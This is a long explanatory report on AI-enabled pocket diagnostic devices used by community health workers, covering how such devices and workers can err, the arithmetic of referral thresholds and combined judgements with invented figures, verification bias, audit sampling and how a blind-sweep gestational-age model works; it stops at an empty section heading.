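# AI-Enabled Pocket Diagnostic Devices Used by Community Health Workers: Safety and Oversight

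## The devices, the workers and who checks the result

AI-enabled pocket diagnostic devices are small instruments that record something from a patient's body and pass the recording to software trained on many earlier recordings. Many are just a phone, with or without an attachment. The software returns a result, such as the age of a pregnancy or the likelihood of tuberculosis, and often a recommendation to refer the patient. Health programmes, many of them in Africa and Asia, are trying these devices where there are too few specialists to take or read ultrasound scans, X-rays or blood slides. The person using the device may have had only hours or days of training on it, and usually cannot tell from the recording whether the result is right.

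### One visit

Delft Imaging's BabyChecker consists of an ultrasound probe connected to a phone that runs its app. According to The Standard's *How AI is revolutionising maternal health in remote villages*, the app guides a community health worker through six sweeps across a pregnant woman's belly, three vertical and three horizontal. Five seconds later, the phone shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means the woman can continue with ordinary antenatal care, and red means she needs immediate referral. Yellow means there are possible complications that are not high-risk, and it leaves the most to the worker's judgement.

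Zainab Husla, a community health worker, uses BabyChecker at a maternal and child health post in Sierra Leone. She told the journalist Atieno that when something is wrong, she refers the woman immediately and then follows up with both the patient and the hospital, which contacts Husla if the woman needs more attention locally. Husla checks 15 to 25 women a day. The same article gives Delft Imaging's total for the whole country as a little over 2,000 women scanned by more than 20 community health workers. One worker at Husla's pace would pass 2,000 in about six months, so presumably most of her daily checks don't involve a scan.

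In rural western Kenya, a woman sent to hospital for a scan may have to travel as far as 40 kilometres, and the fare alone can put the journey out of reach, according to the Gates Foundation's *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* (2026). A wrong red light sends the family on that journey unnecessarily, while a wrong green light may go unnoticed until the birth.

According to New Security Beat, the software reports five things: gestational age (how far the pregnancy has advanced, in weeks and days), the baby's position, its heart rate, the number of babies and the location of the placenta. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, a protocol for a study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, explains that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a scan before 24 weeks for some of these reasons but also to detect fetal anomalies, which are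 not on the list. A green light therefore covers less than "the pregnancy is progressing well", which is what The Standard says it means.

### Who the workers are

The term "community health worker" is loosely defined, which makes studies of these devices harder to interpret. The World Health Organization's guideline on community health worker programmes (WHO, 2020) starts from the International Labour Organization's definition of a worker who provides health education and referrals and helps people reach health and social services. The official task list includes hygiene advice, outreach to pregnant women and the distribution of medical supplies, but not taking or reading images. The guideline also covers a wider group of people based in communities, paid or volunteer, who are not professionals and have less than two years of training but at least some, "if only for a few hours".

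Job titles don't reliably identify community health workers. WHO notes that some countries give the title to people whom the international classification would count as nursing or midwifery staff, while people who do fit the definition may be called promoters, aides or volunteers. A workable definition is a person with short practical training who gives basic care in homes or villages. Nurses and midwives belong to separate professions. The term "minimally trained user" is broader and covers anyone who operates a device after hours or days of instruction, without a specialist qualification in that kind of test. It can include a hospital doctor who has never performed a scan, and good results from such a doctor are weak evidence that a village volunteer would do as well.

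Task sharing means moving a task from specialists to workers with shorter training. WHO's disease-specific guidelines encourage it for parts of HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and maternal care. In ultrasound, nurses and midwives have usually taken on the task. *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology* cites a systematic review in which midwives in several African countries used ultrasound successfully, though their courses and competency tests differed widely. There is no comparable body of experience with community health workers using conventional ultrasound. WHO's guideline for these workers includes referral in the core curriculum and lists diagnosis as an additional subject for those whose role and local regulations allow it. WHO did not assess which services they can deliver to an adequate standard, so the guideline makes no recommendation on whether they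 should scan.

Shortages of equipment and staff help explain the pressure to let community health workers use these devices. According to Gates Foundation slides, Malawi's Nsanje district, which has 800,000 people, had one ultrasound system in 2022, and nurses and midwives are the only staff in most of Kenya's primary health centres. India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who number about 1.02 million, make up the largest community health worker programme in the world. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India, health workers are putting it to the test* reports that each ASHA typically serves about 1,000 people, and that maternal care, immunisation, tuberculosis screening, household enumeration and register-keeping already fill her day.

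### The devices and who holds them

Handheld ultrasound is the most active family of devices in pregnancy care. Besides BabyChecker, it includes a tool from Butterfly Network, an American maker of handheld probes, that estimates gestational age between 16 and 37 weeks and received US clearance in March 2026. Reuters' *AI ultrasound pregnancy tool gets US approval* (2026) reports the company's claim that the tool takes under two minutes and doesn't require the user to capture or interpret images or measure the fetus. The user still has to perform a blind sweep, which means passing the probe along fixed lines over the abdomen without looking for particular views, so that software can interpret the video. Butterfly says the tool is already in use in Malawi and Uganda, and *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* describes its introduction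 in antenatal clinics in Zambia. Clinic staff use it there, so Husla and her colleagues in Sierra Leone are closer to the exception than the rule.

Much of the research takes place far from the settings where these devices are meant to be used. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS)* (Kim, Fischetti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of AI for bedside ultrasound in or for low-resource settings. Only 30% of the studies took place in low- and middle-income countries, while 45% took place in the United States.

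Laboratory staff and clinicians are the main users of two types of device. Automated microscopes photograph a blood slide and count malaria parasites, and laboratory staff normally prepare the slide and run the machine. Cervix cameras photograph the cervix and grade it for signs of precancer, but someone must first insert a speculum, in practice a nurse, midwife or doctor.

AI stethoscopes record heart or lung sounds and flag abnormal ones. So far, mostly doctors and nurses use them. Portable X-ray machines come with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scores a chest image for signs of tuberculosis. A radiographer or technician usually takes the image. CNA reports that doctors at government hospitals in Goa use a CAD product from the Indian company Qure.ai, and that X-ray vans in the Philippines carry the same company's software.

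The kinds of device that community health workers do use tend to need only a phone. ASHAs in parts of India have used an app that checks a recorded cough for signs of respiratory disease and another that estimates a newborn's weight from a short video. Rapid-test readers, which photograph a malaria or HIV test strip and interpret the lines, fit work that many community health workers already do, though clinic staff use them too. Harvard Medical School describes a phone app, still in development, that community health workers in Rwanda use to photograph a mother's surgical wound at home and check for infection.

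The number of programmes depends on what one counts. Miller (2025), who is working on a scoping review with a team at Georgetown University and the Community Health Impact Coalition, published a mapping of AI in community health worker programmes in low- and middle-income countries and revised it in April 2026. It lists 38 programmes, including 23 in sub-Saharan Africa and 14 in South Asia. Miller writes that all 38 met the inclusion criteria, but the post does not give them. He made the first version, *Global Mapping of AI in CHW Programs*, with AI search tools. The mapping is best read as a list of the programmes one careful searcher could find.

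Most of the 38 are also not diagnostic devices. Twenty-two use language models or other generative AI, typically chatbots that answer a worker's questions. Nine use computer vision for tasks such as ultrasound, malaria slides and cervical screening. These categories overlap, and an app that analyses coughs would fall outside the nine. For the revision, Miller compared programmes' claims to be scaling with the places where they actually operated, and reclassified twelve of them as pilots, often in a single district. The revised count is 26 active pilots, seven programmes that are expanding and one at national scale, in Tanzania. Eleven have any peer-reviewed evidence, and only safe+natal, a pregnancy-care programme, has a randomised trial of its AI component.

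### From capture to action

Take a woman whose baby lies bottom first, in the breech position, and follow the result from the probe to the hospital.

1. *Capture.* The worker makes the sweeps. If she moves too fast, presses too lightly or misses part of the abdomen, the baby's head may never enter the video.
2. *Image-quality check.* Software or a person rejects recordings too poor to interpret. The Indian newborn app has such a check. When the worker has recorded the video badly it prompts her for another, according to Shivangi Saxena, who reported in Hindi from the AI summit in Delhi. A lax check lets the bad sweep through. One that is too strict sends the woman home with no result after several attempts.
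3. *Model output.* The model turns the video into a category, here "head down" or "breech", and it can get this wrong on a perfectly good video. The risk rises with domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Kim and colleagues cite a test of deep-learning algorithms on videos from two new handheld machines, 21 from each, in which performance was significantly worse than on a machine in common use.
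4. *Advice.* A rule converts the output into a light or a sentence, often by way of a threshold, the score above which the device reports a positive result or advises referral. The output can be right and the advice wrong. Many babies who are breech at 28 weeks turn by themselves, so a rule that ignored gestational age would send too many women to hospital.
5. *Human action.* The worker decides whether to refer, the woman decides whether to go, and somebody pays for the transport. A worker may disbelieve a correct red light, or find that her instructions have no place for it. Community health workers in Rwanda follow a fixed national decision algorithm, now in a phone app that 1,500 of them had by December 2024. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* raises the concern that this closed decision tree may fail on conditions outside its scope.

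Mistakes at the first four steps look identical to the worker. A careless sweep, a model that fails on an unfamiliar probe and a badly chosen threshold can all produce the same green light. Training can improve the sweep and the final decision, but it does very little about the model or the threshold, because the worker never sees either.

### Who can catch a mistake

In a hospital imaging department, a trained person takes the picture, a specialist reads it, and the file stays on a server where a second specialist can read it again. Bedside ultrasound had already moved away from this arrangement before AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* (Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) points out that acquiring the image, interpreting it and deciding what to do all happen together at the bedside, often by one clinician, so the quality of the decision depends on that clinician's skill. Becoming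 proficient can take months to years. Blind-sweep devices remove the need for most of that learning because the user no longer interprets the image.

The Gates Foundation profiled Christine Watima, a nurse at a health centre in Bungoma County, Kenya, who suspected that a patient was carrying twins although she felt only a single contour through the woman's abdomen. She used a handheld probe that shows live images, which confirmed twins and revealed that one was breech. She referred the woman, who later delivered both boys by planned caesarean. Watima could compare the live images with what she had felt and with her experience. A user who sees only a coloured light has one source of information on the baby's position and no way to inspect it.

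Somebody or something might still catch an error at four points. The nearest is the user, who may be unable to read the scan but can compare the result with the date of the woman's last period, her symptoms, or the findings of an abdominal exam, if the user knows how to do one. A midwife has far more knowledge to draw on for these checks than a volunteer with two weeks of training. Both are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result and overlook evidence against it.

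The software can reject poor recordings and refuse cases outside its range, such as a 12-week pregnancy on a tool cleared for 16 to 37 weeks. These checks are inexpensive and work offline. They offer much less protection against a misreading of a clear picture, because the picture's quality doesn't reveal the error.

A remote expert could see what the user cannot. Yusuf, in *When the ultrasound cannot reach the woman*, cites a study in which local general practitioners, not community health workers, scanned 708 patients with handheld probes while experts more than 300 kilometres away supervised them live. This arrangement needs a good connection and the experts' time, which is scarce. Without a connection, the expert can only review the scan later. TechCabal's *Can AI make childbirth safer in Africa?* describes an offline ultrasound tool that the start-up DeepEcho has designed for community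 health workers on motorbikes, who would upload their scans whenever they find a signal. By then the woman has gone home, and correcting a wrong result means finding her again. The Indian newborn app deletes the video from the phone once it has reached the server, which protects the family's privacy but leaves a supervisor in the village with nothing to review.

One of TechCabal's interviewees argues that when the device shows a low-risk pregnancy, no specialist needs to spend 30 minutes on it. That is the economic case for these devices, and it is reasonable, but it also means that no specialist will see a wrong low-risk result unless the programme has someone re-read a sample of the low-risk results.

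The next facility, which has better equipment and trained staff, is the last possible check on the result. In Goa, a patient navigator tracks alerts from the X-ray software and guides flagged people through specialist review and CT scans. A chest physician there told CNA that this cut a process of three to four weeks to three or four days. But the next facility examines only the people who arrive. The hospital will probably discover that a woman was referred unnecessarily, and in a system like Husla's the worker may hear about it. A woman whom the device wrongly clears never reaches the hospital for that check, and neither the worker nor the manufacturer receives a correction, so feedback from referrals alone will make a device look overcautious even while it is missing cases.

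Ordinary supervision does not close this gap. WHO suggests that supervisors observe community health workers, coach them and use performance data, but rates the certainty of the evidence for this as very low. A supervisor who watches a sweep can correct the angle of the probe, but she is no better able than the worker to tell whether the result shown by the light is correct.

### How studies express accuracy

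Researchers judge whether a device's result is right or wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available test. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 women, 50 of whom have some condition according to the reference standard.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags her | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Device clears her | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

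Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A worker whose device has just flagged a patient needs the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 45 of 140, or 32%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have the condition, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

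A single accuracy figure does not show how many infections an app misses. Harvard Medical School reports that the Rwandan wound app is correct nine times out of ten on average, and that somewhat more than 10% of the mothers concerned develop an infection. An app that classified every mother as uninfected would be correct almost as often but would find no infections. Nothing suggests that the Rwandan app does this, but its sensitivity and specificity would be needed to rule it out.

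The reference standard is also a reason for caution. Kim and colleagues describe an algorithm that detects B-lines, streaks on a lung ultrasound that can indicate fluid, with 93% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Those percentages measure how well the algorithm agreed with experts about what the same 400 clips showed. If a clip missed the diseased part of the lung, and both the software and the experts called it clear, the result would count as correct.

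In the invented table, the 95 women whom the device flagged wrongly would learn of the error at the hospital, if they got there. The five it missed are among the 860 who got a green light, and the worker has not referred any of those 860 to anyone who could detect the missed cases.

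## What arithmetic shows about thresholds, referrals and audits

In the invented table above, 50 of 1,000 women had the condition. Many conditions worth screening for are rarer, and the rarer the condition, the less likely it is that a person who gets a red light has it. Suppose a community health worker screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 (2%) have a disease that the hospital can treat. Her device still has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These numbers are also invented, and the calculations that follow use the same 1,000 people.

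### From 20 cases to nine

The device flags 18 of the 20 cases and misses 2. It also flags 98 of the 980 people who don't have the disease, so the worker refers 116 people in all. Only 18 of them have it, a positive predictive value of about 16%, and roughly five in six of those who travel do so unnecessarily. If 10% of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same device would flag 90 cases and 90 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would be 50%. A worker who moves from a clinic, where sick people come to her, to household visits will find the same device's positive results less reliable because a smaller share of the people she tests have the disease.

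In practice the device's sensitivity and specificity would probably change as well. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* notes that in thyroid scans both figures can shift with the mix of cases, and that predictive values also depend on prevalence. Household visits tend to find earlier and milder disease, which is usually harder to detect.

Healthy people outnumber cases by 49 to 1 in the example, so specificity largely determines the hospital's workload. Raising specificity to 95% halves the false alarms to 49 and increases the positive predictive value to 27%. If sensitivity is raised to 95% instead, the device finds one more case and the positive predictive value hardly changes.

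People who are referred still have to get to the hospital. If half of them arrive, and cases are as likely to arrive as anyone else, 9 of the 20 cases reach care. A perfect device would raise that to 10. Transport that got three-quarters of referred people to the hospital would raise it to 13 or 14 with the device unchanged. Only trials and follow-up can measure how many people actually arrive.

### When a referral is worth the journey

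Let F be the harm of a needless referral and M the net harm of not referring a true case. If the probability that a person has the disease is p, referring her carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, because F arises only if she is healthy. Keeping her at home carries an expected harm of p × M. Referral is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

refer when p > F / (F + M)

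Pauker and Kassirer published this reasoning in 1975 for decisions about treatment. *The threshold model revisited* restates it with a value for each of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. F is the difference the action makes to a healthy person, and M is the difference it makes to a sick one.

If M is 19 times F, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Before the test, each person's probability is 2%, so the worker would refer nobody. A red light raises the probability to 16%, which justifies the journey. A green light lowers it to 0.2%.

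A test is worth doing only if its result can change the decision. With this device and a 5% threshold, it can do so only for people whose probability before testing is between about 0.6% and 32%. A person below that range stays under the threshold even after a red light, and a person above it stays over the threshold even after a green one. This matters for safety because a woman with heavy bleeding or another danger sign may well start above 32%, and testing her does harm if the worker sends her home on a green light.

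Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied the same model to nurses treating fever at rural health posts in Burkina Faso. They divided the harm of treatment by the harm of untreated disease, which gives the same answer as F / (F + M) when M is net of the treatment's own harm. They assumed that treatment caused one death per 10,000 patients, which they thought was probably too high. Untreated malaria killed an estimated 3.7% of children under five and 0.14% of older patients. The resulting thresholds were 0.3% for the children and 7.1% for the older patients.

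The paper then added the price of the drugs and valued each death averted at €3,150, which raised the threshold to 1.1% for children and 52.5% for older patients. At €525 per death averted, the threshold was 5.4% for children, and for older patients the drug wasn't worth its cost even when malaria was certain. The older patients' threshold rose from 7.1% to 52.5% only because the calculation included the €2 cost of treatment and a monetary value for each death averted. A health ministry might reasonably reject both that value and the conclusion.

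Bisoffi and colleagues note that the model also covers the decision to refer. For referrals, distance takes the place of the drug price. If hospital care is worth 20 units to a patient with the disease and the journey is a burden of 1 unit, F is 1 and M is 19. If she lives further away and the burden is 2 units, F rises to 2, M falls to 18, and the threshold rises to 2/20, or 10%. If the hospital is also so full, partly because of false alarms, that it can treat only half of the true cases in time, care is worth 10 units on average, M is 8, and the threshold is 20%. A red light on the health worker's device means only a 16% chance of disease, so on these numbers the worker should not refer even the people whom the device flags.

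Distance can also lower the threshold. A woman whose placenta covers the cervix is in far more danger if she starts to bleed 40 kilometres from an operating theatre than next door to one. For her, M grows with distance too, possibly faster than F.

Software with one fixed cut-off does not adjust for these differences. A lower cut-off misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Suppose it gives the device 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among the 1,000 people, the device then finds one more case but raises 98 more false alarms, which does more harm than good if a missed case is 19 times as harmful as a needless trip. At 10% prevalence, it finds five more cases and raises 90 more false alarms, so the benefit slightly outweighs the harm (5 × 19 = 95, against 90). The best setting for a clinic can therefore be wrong for the villages around it. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and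 colleagues, 2026) treats the cut-off in tuberculosis X-ray software as a local decision about resources for much the same reason.

### Combining the worker with the device

The worker may form her own opinion from the woman's symptoms or by examining her. Suppose that her judgement has 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and that her errors are independent of the device's, so she is no more likely to miss a case that the device missed than any other case.

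*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the two simple ways to combine the judgements the OR rule and the AND rule. Under the OR rule, the worker refers a patient if either judgement is positive. A case goes unreferred only if both judgements miss it (10% × 30% = 3%), so sensitivity is 97%. A healthy person avoids referral only if both judgements clear her (90% × 80%), so specificity is 72%. Under the AND rule, the worker refers a patient only if both judgements are positive. Sensitivity is then 63% (90% × 70%). Specificity is 98%, because a healthy person is referred only if both judgements are false alarms (10% × 20% = 2%).

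| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases referred | Cases missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 70% | 80% | 14 | 6 | 196 |
| Device alone, or a worker who always defers to it | 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| Either positive | 97% | 72% | 19.4 | 0.6 | 274 |
| Both positive | 63% | 98% | 12.6 | 7.4 | 20 |

(The fractions are averages over many groups of 1,000.)

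These rules differ only when the device and the worker disagree, so the choice between them depends on the referral threshold. The probability of disease is 6.4% when the device flags a patient the worker would clear, and 0.8% when the device clears a patient the worker would flag. At a threshold of 5%, the worker should therefore follow the device in both cases, even though her own judgement is much better than guessing. At the 10% threshold of the more distant village, a 6.4% chance no longer justifies the journey, and the AND rule is best. The OR rule makes sense only when the threshold is below 0.8%, which means that a missed case is more than about 125 times as bad as a wasted trip.

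A device that checks for several conditions follows the OR rule, because a positive result for any one of them raises an alarm. If it checks for three conditions with 90% specificity for each, and the errors are independent, 27% of women who have none of the conditions would get at least one false alarm.

If the worker always accepts the device's result, every rule gives 90% and 90%. The programme's nominal human check would add nothing, and its registers would show the worker and the device always agreeing. An independent first reading, in which the worker records her judgement before seeing the AI's result, at least preserves what she thought. She can still abandon that judgement afterwards, and only experiments can establish how often people do.

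The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a statistical paper on tests for animal disease, observes that tests working on similar principles tend to be wrong about the same cases. A worker who looks at the same poor scan as the device will often miss what it missed. Her 70% sensitivity is an average over all cases, but under the OR rule her judgment changes the result only for people the device has cleared. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests have positively correlated results, the second has lower sensitivity among people the first has cleared.

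In the extreme case, the worker misses every case the device misses, wrongly flags everyone the device wrongly flags, and makes further errors of her own. Referring if either is positive (the OR rule) then gives 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which finds no more cases than the device alone and adds 98 false alarms. Referring only if both are positive (the AND rule) gives 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The programme would do better with the device alone than with either rule. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives general limits on the damage. Here, the OR rule sends at most 30% of healthy people to hospital (10% plus 20%), and the AND rule finds at least 60% of cases.

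Fanshawe and colleagues show that assuming independent errors can greatly overstate the benefit of repeating a test. They used hospital laboratory records of patients in Oxford with bowel symptoms who had taken the same stool test twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If its errors had been independent, a second test would have raised the sensitivity to 99%. Instead, the repeat missed the same cancer, sensitivity stayed at 90%, and 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer tested positive. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. Still, a worker who repeats a sweep with the same probe and model shouldn't count on the second result being independent of the first. She would probably learn more from the date of the woman's last period, which doesn't depend on the scan.

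### Why the missed cases stay hidden

When the device is used alone and half of the referred people arrive, the hospital confirms 9 cases and finds 49 false alarms. These records give a correct estimate of the positive predictive value, 9 in 58. But every confirmed case is one the device flagged, so sensitivity calculated from these records would be 100%. This is partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reports that when flagged people are more likely to get the reference test, leaving out people who did not get it usually overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

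Even a badly failing device is hard to detect from counts of referrals or confirmed cases. If its sensitivity dropped from 90% to 50%, perhaps after a software update, it would miss 10 cases instead of 2. The worker's referrals would fall from 116 to 108, but that total typically varies by about 10 through chance alone. Confirmed cases at the hospital would fall from 9 to 5, but the same would happen if the disease had become half as common.

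Comparing workers with each other may help a little. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, studied staff who screened cervical smears at a Montreal hospital laboratory. When the laboratory's overall sensitivity was 85%, readers who called more smears abnormal also missed fewer cases (correlation 0.83). In a subset of readers chosen so that overall sensitivity was 95%, the correlation disappeared. Each comparison included only 11 readers. By analogy, a health worker whose device flags far fewer people than her colleagues' do may be making poor sweeps and deserves a visit, but similar flag rates are no evidence that everyone's sweeps are good.

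### How many cleared results to re-read

The device has cleared 884 people, 2 of whom have the disease. If an expert re-reads their recordings at random, each recording has a 0.23% chance of being a missed case. The chance that n recordings include no missed case is (1 − 0.0023)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 1,300. The device would have to test about 1,500 people, not 1,000, to clear that many. At two minutes each, re-reading the 1,300 recordings would take the expert about 43 hours and turn up three missed cases on average.

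The formula changes when the auditor draws from one closed batch without repeats, because each result she confirms as clear makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be missed cases. She would have to read 686 of these 884 results to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two missed cases. Drawing from everyone screened is less efficient than drawing only from those the device cleared. By the earlier formula, it would take about 1,500 readings instead of 1,300. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) makes the same point about software that shortlists relevant items from a large pool.

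Existing audits of routine diagnosis are much smaller. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* describes Uganda's re-checking of tuberculosis slides, in which a supervisor draws 40 slides a year from each laboratory for a second reader who doesn't know the original result. Forty cleared results from the invented programme would have a 9% chance of including a missed case. The smaller number makes more sense because such schemes aim to identify laboratories with serious problems, not errors on individual slides, according to *Quality Assurance in Sputum Smear Microscopy*, guidance for a national tuberculosis programme. Serious problems are easier to find. If the device's sensitivity had dropped to 50%, re-reading about 270 cleared results would give a 95% chance of finding a missed case.

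An audit that finds no errors is easy to over-interpret. If an event hasn't occurred in n observations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the auditor re-reads 300 cleared results and finds none wrong, up to 1% of all cleared results could still be missed cases, or about 9 of the 884. The device found 18 cases, so this audit result is compatible with a sensitivity of 67%.

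Measuring sensitivity is harder than detecting a failure. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) propose a method for software that searches hospital records. It involves checking everyone the software flags and a random sample of those it clears, then scaling up the misses found in the sample. Suppose the invented programme checked all 116 flagged people and a random half of the 884 cleared ones. Half the time it would find one of the two missed cases, count it as two, and arrive at the correct sensitivity of 90%. A quarter of the time it would find neither and report 100%. In the remaining quarter it would find both, estimate four, and report 82%. No statistical correction can make up for having so few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*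 reaches that conclusion from simulations, and adds that a large random sample of cleared people is the remedy only if they can reasonably undergo the reference test. A second ultrasound is reasonable to ask for, but an invasive test is hard to justify for someone with no sign of disease.

All of these numbers assume that the auditor recognises a missed case when she sees one. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most American laboratories reported sensitivities well above 95% for cervical smears based on re-reading, but sensitivity was around 80% in large blinded studies. The laboratories' estimates were too high because the re-readers caught only 30% of the missed smears, even when mild abnormalities counted. An auditor with that detection rate would need about 4,400 readings for the same 95% chance of finding one of the device's misses. Programmes can test for this by including known positives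 without telling the auditor. *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh cervical screening programme, reports that at least two laboratories there did so. If the baby's head never entered the video, though, no reader can find it, and someone has to scan the woman again.

### Random and targeted audits

*A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) observes that a simple random sample is inefficient when looking for something rare. An audit can instead focus on cases where errors are more likely, such as those where the worker and the device disagree. If their errors are independent, the worker would have flagged about 178 of the 884 people whom the device cleared, and those 178 would include an average of 1.4 of the 2 cases the device missed. A random sample of the same size would include an average of 0.4.

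An audit of disagreements works only if the worker records her own view. If she always defers to the device, there are no disagreements to review. If she misses the same cases as the device, there are many disagreements to review, but none of them is a missed case, because she and the device agreed on all of those.

An audit of poor images can find different errors, such as a worker moving the probe too fast or a quality check letting bad recordings through. Retraining the worker or tightening the check can fix these. The audit will miss clear images that the model misread and a threshold that is wrong for the district. Auditors could also reasonably review results that scored just under the threshold, but this won't find the cases that the model scored far below it.

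In *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, Tavares (2007) compared ways of catching abnormal cervical smears that routine laboratory reading misses. Re-reading a random 10% of the negatives found 7 more, re-reading smears from women with clinical risk factors found 32, and a quick look at every smear before the routine reading found 132. Tavares notes that the random review was nevertheless the most commonly used method. These totals reflect how many smears each method covered as well as how well it selected them. A quick look at everything might suit device programmes if experts can judge a stored sweep in under a minute, which depends on the kind of scan.

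Targeted audits can't measure the overall miss rate, because the auditor deliberately chooses unusual results. Only a random sample of the cleared results can. It is also the only design in which an error that the device made confidently on a clear picture, and that the worker accepted, is as likely to be selected as any other result. Tang and colleagues found in simulations that directing part of the sample towards higher-risk patients improved the estimates when misses clustered among them, but helped little when the risk score predicted misses poorly. They kept each patient's probability of selection known so that the analyst could correct for the uneven sampling. A programme that can afford 300 readings might use half for a random sample and half for disagreements and poor images, as long as it keeps the two sets of results separate.

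### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Every result above depends on numbers that someone has to measure where the device is used: how common the disease is, how well the device works when these workers use it, how good their own judgement is, and how often the worker and the device are both wrong about the same patient. The last number is rarely available, and a study that tests the worker and the device on different patients can't provide it.

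Behaviour is even harder to put into a formula. The threshold gives the best action for minimising expected harm, but people at clinics and in villages have other reasons for what they do. Bisoffi and colleagues report that health workers in earlier malaria studies kept treating patients for malaria after a negative test. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, an interview study in primary care, used the threshold model to explain why health professionals make referrals rather than to prescribe them.

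Patients respond to false alarms too, and their response could cancel the benefit of a more sensitive rule. Referring everyone flagged by either the worker or the device finds 1.4 more cases than using the device alone, but it also refers another 176 healthy people to hospital. If word of those wasted journeys cut the share of referred people who arrive from 50% to 46%, no more cases would reach care than with the device alone.

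## Tests on stored scans: how the models work and whether they transfer

For most devices, the first estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the two measures used in the invented example, come from stored scans. Researchers record scans from people whose true condition they can establish by a more reliable method. Developers then run the model on the recordings and count its errors. These tests are cheap because developers can try ten versions of a model on the same video without another visit from the patient. They can also run the tests without anyone using the finished device.

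### From video to gestational age

A sonographer dates a pregnancy by finding standard views of the fetus, measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone, and putting the sizes into a formula. A blind sweep skips the search for views. *Automated interpretation of prenatal ultrasound using a predefined acquisition protocol* (2019) credits DeStigter and colleagues with introducing the six-sweep version in 2011, and states that any health worker can learn it within two hours. *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video* (2025) used five vertical sweeps, and in most successful cases a single sweep, especially one along the midline, was enough to tell how the fetus was lying.

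Google and its partners at the University of North Carolina and the University of Zambia built an early system that estimates gestational age from such sweeps on a phone. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022) reports the tests, and the preprint, *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022), describes the model in full.

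The user makes three vertical and three horizontal sweeps of about ten seconds each. The software then resizes every frame so that each pixel covers a third of a millimetre of the body. Depth settings vary between scans, so the same head can fill half of one picture and a quarter of another, and a model that couldn't correct for this would overestimate the age of a fetus shown close up. Resizing the frames greatly improved accuracy.

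MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network suited to phones, condenses each frame into a set of numbers called features. Nobody chooses what these features stand for. The network's developers had trained it on ordinary photographs before the Google team trained it further on ultrasound. A second component, a recurrent layer, processes the features frame by frame and keeps a running memory, so its final state reflects all 24 frames of a clip, or about a second of video.

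For each clip the model produces an estimate of the age and a variance, which expresses how far off that estimate is likely to be. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible across all clips:

(predicted age − true age)² / variance + log(variance)

The formula uses the logarithms of both ages, so errors are measured relative to the age. A larger variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. The total is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error for clips of that kind, which pushes the model towards predicting a large variance for clips that barely show the fetus.

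The software averages the estimates from the clips, weighting each one by 1/variance. Suppose two clips give 196 and 200 days, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 days. A third, recorded while the probe had slipped off the fetus, gives 230 days with a standard deviation of 20. The plain average is 209 days, and the weighted average is 199.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a weighted average assumes independent errors, so it would make the pooled age look far more certain than it is. A baby who is big for its age looks too old in every clip. For sixty clips with a standard deviation of 5 days each, the formula would give a pooled standard deviation of less than a day, but the system's errors in practice averaged about four days. A device that shows its user a margin of error should base it on tests of whole visits.

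A separate model estimates the probability that the baby is not head down. It analyzes each sweep as a whole, then averages the probabilities across sweeps. Gomes and colleagues set its threshold at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal on scans reserved for tuning. This rule is convenient, but it doesn't account for how much worse a missed breech is than an unnecessary journey. Neither model produces intermediate measurements, so a supervisor has no outline of the head to compare with the image.

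### How the 2022 system performed

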